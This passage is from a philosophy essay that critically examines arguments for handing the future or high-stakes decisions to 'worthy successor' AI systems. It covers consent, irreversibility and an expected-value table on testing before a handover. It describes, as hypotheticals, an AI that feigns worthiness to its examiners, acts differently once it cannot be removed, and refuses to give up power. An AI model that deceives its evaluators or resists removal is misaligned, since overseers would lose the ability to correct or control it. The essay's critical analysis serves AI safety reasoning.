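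Patel objected that kinship isn't enough to make a successor acceptable, since Nazis were human and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He thought we should give AI systems good values, as we try to do with children, without planning their whole lives. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give, Patel said he didn't think so, but that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Patel is surely right, because parents can teach a child not to be cruel even if they are unsure about the meaning of life.

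Sutton also warns against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". He has a point about the distant future and the far side of the galaxy, since nobody alive has much of a claim to either. But present people already live on Earth and, like a family that has lived in a house for forty years, they aren't being presumptuous if they refuse to make way for more intelligent newcomers.

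### Who judges a worthy successor

Aristotle thought the best flutes should go to the best flute players, because playing well is what flutes are for. Faggella argues similarly that the future should belong to whoever can do most with it. He thinks an AI could have far more of whatever makes us valuable, including the ability to discover kinds of value we can't imagine. He concludes that if we can build such an AI, we should build it and let it inherit the future.

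The definition of a worthy successor makes this argument more attractive than it might sound. A successor is worthy only if *you* would gladly prefer it to humanity, so accepting the argument doesn't commit you to giving way to something you would regard as a monster. Most conceivable AI systems would fail this standard, and a company that took it seriously would have to hold back any system that hadn't met it.

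Aristotle, however, was discussing how to distribute flutes, and his principle doesn't imply that a virtuoso may take one from a beginner who owns it. The definition also doesn't specify who "you" are. Faggella might gladly prefer a mind that horrified a farmer in the valley, but his preference wouldn't make it worthy to rule her.

Somebody also has to judge the successor before it takes over, and the judges will know less than it does. People can judge someone more knowledgeable by their track record, as when a patient chooses a surgeon by asking how his previous patients are doing. But nothing has ever inherited the world, so no successor would have a track record of doing so. A mind could run a town well for thirty years and still behave differently once nobody could remove it from power, as some elected presidents have done.

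Moral wisdom is especially difficult to check. A grandmaster baffled by a chess program's move can play on and see who wins. There is no similar test if a supposedly worthy mind announces that the valley's residents ought to die. The residents could take its verdict as a discovery beyond their understanding or as proof that the engineers had made a terrible mistake, and they couldn't tell from the verdict alone which was right.

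A mind that wanted power would have every reason to seem worthy, and it might be charming and patient with its examiners until the examination ended. If it were persuasive enough, people might gladly prefer it because of its influence on them. Their preference might still be well founded, but judging that would require knowing how they came to hold it.

### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

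The engineers in the valley see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the new minds will destroy the town downstream. If twenty thousand people live there, the expected number of deaths is twenty, and each resident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed. Each resident would face the same risk from a new motorway that was certain to kill about twenty of them at random.

Similar odds for each individual don't show that the risk from the minds and the risk from a motorway need the same justification. People accept motorways without each being asked for permission, but they use the road themselves and can vote for a lower speed limit after the first few deaths, and a court can order the builders to compensate the bereaved. If the minds destroy the town, nobody will be left to vote or be compensated. Even if nothing goes wrong, most of the benefit goes to the minds.

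Almost anything worth doing slightly endangers somebody, so a rule requiring consent from everyone at risk would let one person block a vaccine factory. Such a rule would leave people worse protected from disease and hunger than they are now.

One could also ask what people *would* agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. This works fairly well for an unconscious patient who needs an operation, because the operation is for her benefit. Succession is more like taking her kidney for someone else. Some countries presume consent to organ donation, but they take the organs after death and let anyone opt out.

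The remaining option is a vote. A majority may decide where to build a power station, and the losers can reasonably be expected to accept the decision, partly because they may win the next vote. A vote to hand the world permanently to machines would give them no later chance to reverse the decision. It also couldn't include their grandchildren, who would have to live with the result or might never be born. And a majority in one country couldn't speak for people elsewhere, who would face the same risks.

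In his interview with Patel, Sutton observes that most people already have little influence over atom bombs or governments. Faggella's podcast episode with him is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. A farmer has almost no say in foreign policy, but that is a poor reason to take away the power she does have, which is more than it seems. Even dictators depend on people to grow food, drive trains and carry rifles, and they sometimes fall when those people refuse. Rulers who could use machines for all of this would not have to fear a strike.

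Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes Faggella saying that people at the big laboratories know advanced AI is "likely to end humanity" but have incentives not to talk about it. He offers no evidence there of what they know, and many people at laboratories discuss such dangers in public. If he were right, the charge would be serious, because nobody can consent to a risk that others are hiding from her, just as Kant's lender could not consent to a lie.

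Sutton's principles seem to require more than he recognizes. He calls it aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want other things and the result is conflict. But someone who builds a successor to humanity also makes the future go one way for everybody. If change must be voluntary, people are entitled to refuse it. He could reply that people can choose how succession happens even if they can't choose whether it does, as a judge facing compulsory retirement can still choose her last case. That would at least give people a say in the timing, and many might choose to delay it.

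### Decisions nobody can take back

Even an advocate of succession has a reason to wait. People who refuse to build a successor this year can change their minds next year, but they can't reverse a decision to build one once it has taken over and is too strong to remove.

Suppose that keeping human control is worth 30 on some scale, a good successor 100, and a bad one −100. The engineers think there is a 70 percent chance that the successor would be good. They could hand over power at once, or first spend twenty years on tests, which would forfeit benefits worth 5 whatever the results.

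| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control for good | 30 | 30 |
| Hand over now, with no way back | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 | 40 |
| Test, and hand over only if the minds are good | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 − 5 | 74 |
| Test, learn nothing, and hand over anyway | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 − 5 | 35 |

If the tests work, waiting is worth almost twice as much as handing over power now, because people avoid the bad successor and still get the good one. Someone who compared only the first two plans would hand over now. If people could easily take power back, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear, because they could try the minds out and dismiss the bad ones.

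The last row shows the weakness of this argument. Tests are worth doing only if they reveal something, and worthiness is hard to test. An advocate might also say that a careless rival will build a bad successor while the engineers are still testing. That may be true, but the rival may be saying the same about the engineers, and both would gain from an agreement to slow down. The table also covers only how good the results would be. Even with a perfect test, the engineers wouldn't know whether they had the right to hand over what belongs to other people.

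### Letting wiser machines decide

Some people would keep humanity and give up only its power to make the largest decisions. In an essay for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that most high-stakes decisions should pass to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons. Past societies have usually been wrong about something terrible, such as slavery or torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first that wasn't. Bentham's Bulldog worries most that we will mistreat digital minds, which may eventually vastly outnumber us.

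The essay sets conditions for the handover. There should first be strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming. They should be very good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge, and stable in what they want unless they find reasons to change. They should not want to make their present values permanent. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company, and people should have consulted them for a period while still making the decisions themselves.

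These conditions are more definite than Faggella's standard, though some of the same problems remain. A panel of philosophers can judge whether an argument is clever more easily than whether its conclusion is true. The essay suggests letting several AI systems decide only where they agree, which would make it harder for one company to seize power through its own system. But if the systems were trained on much the same text, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

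Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a fair compromise among moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world in which people muddle along would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, muddling along is worth less than 1. A handover with a 2 percent chance of reaching the best world, and otherwise producing nothing of value, would then look better than keeping control and muddling along. The essay doesn't recommend such a gamble, and its conditions are meant to prevent one. But although these figures are only guesses, an impatient reader who accepted them would be tempted to drop the conditions.

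The essay compares handing power to AI systems with representative democracy, in which we already let others decide for us. The comparison leaves out elections, which let voters dismiss a foolish representative. The essay's conditions don't guarantee that people could dismiss the machines. AI systems willing to revise their values might still be unwilling to give up their power. The essay adds that if disenfranchising people were wrong, sufficiently wise AI systems would realize this and act on it. Perhaps they would, but people would then have a voice only because the machines allowed it.

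The essay also argues that the harm to each disenfranchised human would be small compared with the benefit to billions of digital minds. This would be persuasive if those minds already existed and we were tormenting them. But they don't exist yet, and we could avoid tormenting them by not creating them, or by legally protecting them from cruelty without putting them in charge. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that once digital minds are numerous, we could prevent a handover only by denying them political rights. Limits on how fast they may copy themselves, of the kind Shulman and Bostrom discuss, would be another way.

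Of the six acts, the proposal mainly involves removing human control over the future. It does not require anyone to die or stop having children, but it does expose people to risk, because a mistaken handover could be disastrous. Whether people would have consented depends on how the handover happened. According to the essay, it might happen gradually, through a bargain, or because people came to appreciate how often they are wrong, but at some point somebody would have to give AI systems control of the legal system. That would be a definite decision, and people could insist on making it by a vote.

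Under the compromise in which people keep the solar system, they would go on governing every place where any of them lives, and the machines would decide what happens around distant stars that no human has ever controlled. It is hard to say what a farmer, for example, would lose by this. She might reasonably ask who would make the machines keep the bargain in a thousand years, when they had the resources of the rest of the galaxy and her descendants had only those of the solar system.
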